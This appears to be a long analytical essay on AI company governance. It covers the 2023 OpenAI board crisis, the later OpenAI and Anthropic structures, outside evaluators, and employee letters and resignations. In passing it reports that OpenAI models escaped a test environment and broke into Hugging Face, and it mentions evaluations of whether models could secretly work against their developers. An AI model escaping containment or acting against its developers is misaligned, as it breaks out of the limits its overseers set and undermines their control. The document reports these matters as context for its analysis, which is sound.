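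On this evidence, the four directors do not fit the definition of softliners. One could object that independent directors with no shares and a duty to humanity were outsiders, and that their power to dismiss Altman was a form of power-sharing. OpenAI had presented its structure in roughly this way. If so, OpenAI had already made an opening to outsiders, who lost when the crisis tested it.

### Why the board lost

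Loyalty to Altman was real in some cases. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had made any public offer, and they could not have known that it would hire them. Their resignations are stronger evidence of commitment than the letter, because signing on Monday carried so little risk. For the other 700, it is hard to separate affection for Altman from fear of being left behind. Sutskever, who worked with them every day, had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way."

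A less flattering explanation is that employees were protecting their shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale at risk. *The fallout from the weirdness at OpenAI* (The Economist, 2023) puts the expected valuation at nearly $90 billion. The technology writer Siegler, citing The Information, reports that Lightcap texted Altman and Nadella during the crisis that paying employees for their equity would take $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested share. The $25 billion averages about $32 million each for 770 people, though the actual holdings must have been very unequal.

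That is a strong reason to want Altman back, but it doesn't quite explain the signatures. If the revolt succeeded, all employees' shares would recover, whether or not they had signed. The money therefore adds the same amount to W and L and doesn't change the threshold, just as a wish for political reform doesn't change it for an official in a dictatorship. An employee who cared only about her shares could have let the others sign. Equity affects the choice mainly if employees expected Microsoft to pay for the shares of those who moved. The American Bazaar reports that Nadella testified to an estimate of nearly $25 billion for bringing everyone over, so top executives took the idea seriously. It is unclear how much employees knew about it when they signed. The obvious test would be to compare signatories by the size of their holdings, but no public breakdown does this.

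Sutskever's stake was among the largest, and he testified that he was not concerned about losing it. His lawyer refused to let him say in the deposition what it was worth. His stated motive was to save the company. That is consistent with his opposition to the Anthropic merger and his answer to Toner, but a man with billions at stake would also be expected to say it.

The board's silence is the most widely attested factor. The employees complained about it in their letter, the executives demanded an explanation, Nadella couldn't get one, and even the chief executive the board had just appointed wanted evidence. The directors gave the public only one sentence of explanation, although they had a 52-page memo. They may have been protecting Murati, who had supplied the screenshots and was now running the company, or following legal advice. They may also have realized how much of the memo was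 secondhand.

Secrecy had helped the directors win the vote. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have ended the discussions had he known about them, the directors couldn't have prepared employees, investors or Microsoft. But secrecy also left them on Friday with a decision that nobody outside the board had agreed to support. In Przeworski's terms, they removed a leader before organizing an alternative, while Altman's side had one within a day.

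An explanation alone probably would not have saved the directors. Murati knew most of what was in the memo and still signed the letter, as did the memo's author. Evidence that Altman had misled the board might have persuaded some researchers, but it would not have given them an employer if the company fell apart. A prompt and specific account could still have slowed the revolt, especially on Friday and Saturday, before Microsoft's offer was public and while employees were still unsure whether the revolt would succeed. The directors needed that time to find money and a chief executive the staff would accept.

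### Formal and actual control

The board kept its legal powers throughout those five days. It appointed two interim chief executives, and on Tuesday it could still have refused to reinstate Altman. Neither the employees nor Microsoft had a vote, but the employees could leave and Microsoft could hire them, which would have left the board in control of a company with few people in it. The directors held the highest authority in the company, but the people whose work gave that authority its value were following Altman. Zhao Ziyang was in a similar position in Beijing in 1989, when he held the highest party office but someone else commanded the army.

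The directors' one strong threat was to let OpenAI fail. Toner had told the executives that this could be consistent with the mission, so they had some reason to take the threat seriously. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff made the threat almost ineffective. Staff who moved there would continue the same research inside an ordinary company, with no nonprofit board above them. If the directors had refused to give way, they would have lost their influence without stopping any of the work. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission. Even a director who cared only about safety could have concluded that it was better to settle.

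Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors. Nadella acknowledged messages in which he vetoed some proposed directors and approved others. According to GeekWire, he objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He testified that he had proposed mostly general business leaders because he didn't think that "the challenge was safety." Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. Taylor, who now chairs the board, pointed out that the outgoing directors technically appointed their successors. They had little room, though, to appoint anyone whom Microsoft and Altman opposed.

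Hetzner wrote that week that OpenAI was under Microsoft's "de-facto control," which seems too strong. Nadella needed the researchers as much as they needed an employer, and buying out their shares would have cost Microsoft more than it had invested in OpenAI up to then. He preferred that OpenAI stay intact, even though he didn't own it. The staff could not easily have moved together without Microsoft, which could not have attracted them without Altman. Their power came from acting jointly, and it worked as a veto over one board decision, without giving regulators, courts or the public any say.

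The settlement promised the departing directors an investigation and a board without Altman. The investigation ended in March 2024 without a public report, and Altman rejoined the board the same month. The departing directors had negotiated these terms but could no longer enforce them, because they had given up their seats. D'Angelo was the only one of the four still on the board.

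## What boards, trusts and outside evaluators can do against executives

OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 even though the bylaws supported them. Since then, OpenAI has changed its legal structure, Anthropic has listed its shares publicly, and both companies have promised to admit outside evaluators. Insiders who disagree with their executives can now appeal to several bodies that have some formal power. Under the definition of power-sharing, the test for each body is whether the leadership could take that power back without outside consent.

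| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the company's directors | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of them | A trust elects three of seven and nominates a fourth; shareholders elect the other three |
| Who can remove them | The Foundation, at any time | The trust can remove its three but needs consent to remove the fourth |
| Who can block a release | A committee of the Foundation | The board; the trust has no direct veto |
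| Who can change the arrangement | The company, within limits it agreed with two states | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve the trust |
| Known use against executives | The nonprofit dismissed Altman in 2023, under older rules | No clear case |

### OpenAI since October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept about a quarter of the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Special voting rights, described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, give the Foundation control regardless of the size of its stake, because it alone appoints the company's directors.

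OpenAI wanted to restructure in order to raise capital, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. Because it is registered in Delaware and based in California, it needed both states' attorneys general not to object. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticized the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained in return. This looks more like a pact than anything that happened in November 2023, because OpenAI's leaders gave up some freedom to get something they needed and only outsiders could grant.

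OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) contains the concession that the campaign's critics consider most important. It requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money, when they decide about safety and security. A director who wants to delay a model no longer has to answer the objection that she is costing investors billions. But the rule does not determine her decision, because she could sincerely believe that staying ahead of less careful rivals serves the mission.

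Another concession concerns the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Delaware's attorney general described its authority as "up to and including halting the release of models", according to Transformer. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, leads the committee, attends the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. Paul Christiano, who has worked at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also joined the committee, according to the Foundation.

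It is not publicly known whether the committee has ever stopped a release that executives wanted. The lack of a well-known veto is hard to interpret, because executives who expect a veto may hold a model back themselves, or the committee may never have objected.

The Foundation's power to replace directors has a more obvious weakness. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must be off the company's board within a year, but the rest may sit on both. *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors, including Altman, so as many as six could be supervising themselves, and some of those six would have to vote for their own removal in order to dismiss the company's board.

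Directors and committee members are insiders, so even a veto that worked perfectly would be a check within the ruling group. The attorneys general are outsiders, but they have no vote on any model, and Delaware's is entitled only to advance notice of significant changes in governance. Still, OpenAI apparently cannot rewrite the agreement by itself, so the attorneys general have a small share of power over the company's rules. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) thinks that if the structure gets in the way of a stock-market listing, OpenAI may ask them to modify it, and he would not bet against Altman getting his way.

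### Anthropic's trust before the listing

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust. In an Associated Press story that La Nación published as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the legal scholar Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter to illustrate the effect of that status. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered factors other than the price.

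Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the law allows directors to consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. For this reason, the company created a group of five trustees who would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains who could amend it. The trustees could do so with the stockholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also amend it without the trustees, which the lawyers described as a kind of failsafe.

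Critics saw the failsafe as a weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything Anthropic's stockholders disliked. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, examined the company's charter and came close to the opposite conclusion, that Anthropic could not disempower the trust as long as the trust kept its special stock, though it admitted that this "seems crazy". An employee deciding whether to take a complaint to the trustees needs to know how much power they have, and she probably could not work that out if careful readers of the documents could not.

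According to the business ethicist Kingston, directors appointed by the trust became a majority of Anthropic's board only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. Earlier, during the OpenAI crisis, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. His answer reassured investors, but it also suggests that the trust may be of little help in removing a chief executive.

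### Anthropic's trust after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the company's trust can appoint four of the seven directors, which would give it control of the board. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* summarizes the filing in more detail and describes more limited powers. The trust elects three directors by itself. It nominates a fourth, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and the founders are expected to control that committee.

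The founders control the remaining three seats in practice. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they own a company called Founder LLC, whose single share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote in the company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four of the seven founders can therefore fill those three seats, however many shares the public buys.

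Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of its board. Controlled companies do not need an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its own, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's formal control of the board therefore allows Amodei, a founder, to sit on the committee that limits the trust.

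The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If they became convinced that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could replace their three directors with people who shared their view. If the founders' three directors disagreed, the seventh director would decide, and the trustees could not replace her unless the committee agreed. Amodei would lose his job or be overruled only if someone the founders had accepted sided against them. The seventh director would be in the same position as the fourth director at OpenAI in 2023, who cast the deciding vote.

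The founders could still dissolve the trust if all seven agreed and a majority of voting shareholders approved, according to NPR. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralize their rights. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing the same way. As recently as June, Fortune said a supermajority of investors could end the trust. The listing seems to have made the trustees safer from investors, but not from the people they are supposed to supervise.

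Any one founder can save the trust by refusing to dissolve it, so the trust is most secure when the founders are divided. If each independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to dissolve it, all seven would agree only 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). But they are unlikely to decide independently, because they left OpenAI together and have stayed united since. The real figure could be much closer to 90 per cent.

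According to Zvi, Anthropic's employees hold special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. NPR estimates that the company's 5,300 employees own $232 billion of equity, an average of about $44 million each. At OpenAI, employees with valuable shares helped to defeat the board. The Anthropic employees with the most votes should care less about the share price because they have pledged the most shares. They may still care somewhat, since a higher price also means more money for their charities.

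Anthropic's trust will gain power once enough founders have left, because the founders' special share will then expire. Zvi expects this to happen long after the period when Anthropic thinks the most important decisions will be made. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its chair, Buddy Shah, comes from global health, and its newest member, Chris Stubbs, is a Harvard astrophysicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October.

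The best evidence that the trust has influenced a decision is the delay of Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Gadinis told NPR that the trust and the founders were aligned, which helped them hold the release back for several months. He added that they felt they were leading the field at the time. This shows that the trust can support founders who want to wait, but not that it could force a delay they opposed.

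### Founder control at Meta

Meta has no comparable trust. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on the board that supervises him. Other shareholders can raise issues at annual meetings but cannot outvote him. According to The Straits Times, Meta for years resisted activists who raised children's safety at these meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue.

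Anthropic's seven founders together have a share of the votes similar to Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta, but they have to agree among themselves, which makes a split possible. A founder who holds a majority alone, as Zuckerberg does, could open his company to outside oversight without persuading any colleagues. He could end that oversight just as easily unless he had bound himself by contract or law.

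### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can find things out about a company and, if the company lets them, tell others, but they have no shares and no vote on its board. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, followed by coordination across the industry and then between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the wider call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

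It is unclear whether an embedded evaluator has started work at either company. The closest thing so far is an 11-week investigation by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic gave METR's researchers internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, and let them interview staff. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who wrote that the investigation began well before the promise and is separate from it.

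In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI that helps with the research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators were allowed to disclose the redactions, which they did in the report, and to publish their main conclusions about risk.

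McCandlish said the evidence was redacted because it was commercially sensitive and because it could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, though secrecy also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. Outsiders have to trust METR's account of the evidence and Anthropic's judgment that it needed to be hidden.

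Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' report on the investigation with Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. METR's staff can say publicly that a line appears to have been crossed, but Anthropic decides whether it agrees, what to do about it, and whom to invite next time.

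Publicity may still have some effect. An Anthropic employee who thinks the company is moving too fast can now cite an outside report instead of leaking internal data, which makes speaking up less risky. In Przeworski's terms, the report is a signal that all her colleagues have seen.

President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It provides for an outside auditor and a board committee, which would give the auditor a formal link to directors who can act on a warning. METR had no such link. But the accord is voluntary, so a company's leaders can withdraw whatever they have granted under it. A separate federal program for testing new models before release is also entirely voluntary, according to NPR.

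### How the powers might hold up

These bodies may restrain executives partly through decisions that outsiders never see. An executive who knows that Kolter's committee can stop a release has a reason to fix problems before the committee meets. A formal veto also reduces the number of people a worried employee has to convince. In November 2023, more than 700 people had to threaten to leave before OpenAI's board gave in. A safety researcher with an alarming test result may now need to persuade only a majority of a small committee, and the mission-only rule protects members who agree with her.

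However, the committee depends on the company for most of its information. It can stop a release, but it cannot stop researchers from leaving afterwards or a rival from releasing something similar. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, investors who dislike such a decision cannot outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares, and employees would see the effect on their own wealth within minutes.

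Both arguments may be right about different decisions. A committee or trust can probably win a delay of weeks or months, especially when the company is ahead and some executives already have doubts. None has yet forced a developer to give up a model that its executives, staff and investors all wanted, and the events of 2023 suggest that such an attempt would fail unless money and an employer were ready for those who supported it.

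The government agency that Amodei asked for in June would address part of this problem. According to The Decoder, he wants qualified third parties to test models before release for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, much as aircraft must pass inspection before they fly. The evaluators would report to someone with authority over the company, and its leaders could not end the testing by no longer inviting them. That would be power-sharing, but Congress would have to create it because boards and trusts cannot.

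## What employee letters and resignations have obtained

Most employees of an AI developer have no vote on its board and no way to invoke its trust, but they can sign a letter or resign and say why. AI workers have done both many times since 2018, and several of their employers changed course afterwards. It is often unclear whether the employees caused the change, because executives may have wanted it too. A company can also do everything a letter asks without giving anyone outside the company the power to make a decision.

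### Four letters

The table leaves out the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023, whose signers threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Fortune (2023) reported that week.

| Letter | Signers | Share of staff | Demand | Threat | Response | Did an outsider gain a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven protest, April 2018 | About 4,000 at Google | About 5% | Quit a Pentagon program and never build technology for war | None in the letter, but about a dozen people resigned | Google let the contract lapse and ruled out AI weapons, then dropped that rule in 2025 | No |
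| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | 13 current and former employees, 11 of them from OpenAI | Far below 1% | Freedom to criticize and safe ways to report risks | None | No developer is known to have accepted the whole list | No |
| Letter on military use, February 2026 | Over 200 at Google and OpenAI on the first count | Below 1% | Refuse domestic surveillance and fully autonomous warfare | None reported | Unclear | None known |
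| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 on launch day, later 1,386 | 4–5% by LinkedIn headcounts, 8–10% by one signer's guess | US support for tools to slow AI development | None | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | No |

Project Maven used AI to analyze footage from military drones. Two months after the letter, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that excluded weapons. This is the clearest success in the table, because the employees named a specific decision and the company reversed it. The protest changed what Google did for several years, but the company's leaders still made the decisions. They wrote the principles by themselves and were free to rewrite them, which they did in February 2025.

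"Right to Warn" asked for protections that could have lasted longer. It asked developers to stop using contracts to silence critics, to let staff report risks anonymously to directors, regulators and independent experts, and to promise not to retaliate. In Przeworski's terms, these protections would reduce what employees lose by joining a revolt that fails. In 2025, California granted part of this through SB 53, a law that protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Companies cannot repeal that protection. It is uncertain how much the letter contributed to the law.

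In February 2026, more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter in solidarity with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That first count comes from Awesome Capital's *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), a blog's copy of a news report. The signers said the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

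Whether they were right depends on what each company would do if it knew its rival would refuse. Suppose a company values the four possible outcomes in one of two ways.

| | Both refuse | Only the rival refuses | Neither refuses | Only this company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers to refuse if the rival does | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Prefers to accept whatever the rival does | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

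Let r be the probability that the rival refuses. With the values in the first row, refusing is worth 1 + 3r and accepting is worth 2 + r, so the company refuses if r is above one half. A letter with signers at both companies can raise r, perhaps by enough to make the company refuse. With the values in the second row, refusing is worth 1 + 2r and accepting is worth 2 + 2r. Accepting is better by one point whatever r is, so learning where the rival stands doesn't change the company's choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies would gain if both refused, but each does better by accepting. For both to refuse, they need someone who can enforce an agreement.

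### "Pacing the Frontier"

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position on slowing down as a prisoner's dilemma. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement that AI workers published on 28 July, in effect describes it the same way. It says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also says that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signers therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace development.

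The statement's timing helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The word "pacing" came from Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter she later wrote with her colleagues Korbak and Balesni. They count 394 people at OpenAI who signed the statement.

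The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on launch day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), when it had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly a quarter of the signers kept their names off a statement that, in some cases, their own chief executives or chief scientists had signed. Some may have wanted privacy, but others probably didn't know how their employers would react.

Estimates of the share of employees who signed the letter differ by a factor of two, but on either estimate at least nine in ten did not sign. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces Andrew Trask's launch-day count of 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8 per cent of its employees), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 at Google and its AI unit DeepMind (1.9 per cent). Trask took the numbers of employees from LinkedIn, so they presumably include many sales and administrative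 staff. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a later total from Wang of 1,386 signers, which she guessed was 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees. Her guess implies a workforce of 14,000 to 17,000, whereas Trask's figures give 26,000 for three companies alone.

The signers' rank was more unusual than their number. They included Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. If a revolt needs particular people more than it needs a majority, this group was stronger than its 4 or 5 per cent share suggests.

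The organizers got so many important people to sign by asking only that someone build tools for slowing AI development, which people could support even if they disagreed about whether to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he thinks the companies must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

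Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, objected that "emerging risks" could mean today's security breaches to one reader and the end of humanity to another. Zvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and that a blunter text would have lost important signers. Both seem right, because the wording gained signatures but also made it easy for a company to agree without committing itself to anything.

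### Concession or absorption

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement almost immediately. OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if development accelerated enough, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) was published.

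Neither endorsement was clearly a concession, meaning something the company would otherwise have avoided doing. In June, before the statement came out, Anthropic had released research on the need for tools to pace development, and Altman and Pachocki had called for an international organization that could slow it. The endorsements set no date and required no change in training or release, so the companies would have lost nothing by agreeing if the US government never acted.

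It is also slightly misleading to say that the companies absorbed the protest. A leadership absorbs a protest when it adopts its critics' language to avoid doing what they want, as when a dictator creates a ministry of reform and gives it no budget. The statement demanded nothing of the companies, so they had nothing to evade. At Anthropic it was hardly a protest, because employees who signed were agreeing with the chief executive.

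Signers at Meta came closer to openly disagreeing with their employer. Its chief scientist, a vice-president for AI research and its director of alignment and risk all signed a statement on which the company would not comment. Mark Zuckerberg was still among those who wanted to move at full speed that autumn, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. If staff had won the endorsements at OpenAI and Anthropic from reluctant executives, one would look for a similar effect at Meta, but none is visible.

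At most companies, the statement was a joint appeal by employees and some of their leaders to a government. Przeworski thought that a regime starts to crack when insiders look for support among people it has excluded. The signers also looked outside, but to a government that was already using its power over AI companies without their invitation. Nolan reports that in the two months before the letter, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of another. The administration used export law in both cases.

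President Trump also did not accept the signers' invitation to do more, though he had the authority to enforce a slowdown. After meeting technology executives in late September, he said that the industry needed no government guardrails and should police itself, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*.

The endorsements may still help employees later. OpenAI can hardly call a slowdown unthinkable now, and a researcher who argues for one can quote the company's own words. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps create "common knowledge", meaning that people know a fact and also know that others know it. An employee who privately worried about automated research in June could see by August that over a thousand colleagues and competitors shared at least part of that worry.

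### Resignations

Signing a letter carries little risk when the boss has signed too, so a signature is weak evidence of how strongly an employee feels. Colleagues have more reason to believe someone who resigns, because she gives up a job, often a very well-paid one. But once she leaves, she can no longer argue her case in meetings.

OpenAI lost several safety and policy staff in 2024. Fortune (2024) lists Ilya Sutskever, who had led the attempt to fire Altman, and Jan Leike, who ran the Superalignment team with Sutskever. The team was meant to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike said as he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products." Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her departure soon afterwards.

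Outsiders learned from these departures that something was wrong, but they gained no say in OpenAI's decisions. Leike moved to Anthropic and signed the 2026 statement as an employee there. His exit strengthened a competitor he presumably trusted more and left OpenAI's leaders with one fewer senior critic. This is the weakness Hirschman saw in exit, although OpenAI did lose a researcher it would probably have liked to keep.

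Far more people heard about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. After three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, he wrote on X on 8 September 2026 that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

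Earlier critics had mostly spoken after their colleagues fell silent, but people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, treats this as the main difference from previous resignations, and Huamani counts two such employees. The second dissenter matters a great deal in a cascade, because people can dismiss a single dissenter as an eccentric. Anthropic could also still have punished these employees, a risk Coxon no longer ran. Other employees who saw them agree with him in public could revise their own estimates of how risky dissent would be.

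Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei promised embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman matched the promise. Amodei had already asked for a government agency in June and signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, so Coxon may have influenced the essay's timing more than its content. According to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon posted, and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown increased it further. Executives who already wanted a slowdown had a larger audience that week than they could have expected a month earlier.

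The promise led OpenAI to sign agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

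Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented them as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Either way, OpenAI still decides what to do about the findings, so the agreements are a form of liberalization.

### Why companies listen to researchers

According to Curi, the scarce researchers who make models more capable have favorable vesting schedules, which determine when they own the shares in their pay. A researcher whose shares vest early loses less by leaving. Companies also let these researchers criticize competitors and give their own opinions on X, so they can build a public following that an employer doesn't control.

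A simple calculation shows why a company might respond even if nobody threatens to resign. Suppose that a decision makes each of n researchers more likely to leave by d, and that replacing one of them costs V. The decision then costs the company n × d × V on average. If 50 researchers each become one percentage point more likely to leave, and replacing each costs $100 million, the expected cost is

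50 × 0.01 × $100 million = $50 million.

Executives have reason to drop any policy worth less than that. Suppose the same 50 people want the company to give up a model worth $2 billion. Giving it up would make financial sense only if each of them became 40 percentage points more likely to leave. The figures are invented, though pay packages in the hundreds of millions make $100 million plausible for a few people. The calculation suggests that researchers should find it fairly easy to change a policy when doing so would cost the company little, and much harder when the policy earns it a lot of money.

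The threat also depends on where people can go. OpenAI staff warned their managers in 2026 that the company's political involvements could drive talent to Anthropic, according to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026), which summarized leaked internal messages published by Semafor. A rival with a stricter reputation makes this warning more credible, because an unhappy researcher can move there without giving up frontier work. If Anthropic's reputation declined, OpenAI's staff would lose some bargaining power.

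### What staff changed at OpenAI

The political involvement was through Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The group opposes rules that it believes would hold AI back. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had committed $50 million to the wider network and paid half of it by the summer of 2026. Leading the Future's targets included Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI developers. The group spent about $8.2 million against him in a congressional primary that he narrowly lost.

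At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees asked Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's connection with Leading the Future, according to one employee's account in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a blog post to staff, Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. In the post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Some employees were pleased, and one pointed out that they could now show the post to congressional staff.

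Transformer found the post incomplete. Lehane had advised on the creation of Leading the Future, and the director of an affiliated group had described OpenAI as one of his funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money. If employees wanted OpenAI to stop influencing Leading the Future, it is unclear that they gained much from a statement that the company had no influence.

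Seven OpenAI employees went further and gave more than $215,000 to an opposing super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who favor stricter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of this. Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly one per cent of what Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised. The employees gave less than Brockman, but they took a dispute inside OpenAI to voters and candidates, which makes them some of the clearest softliners among its staff.

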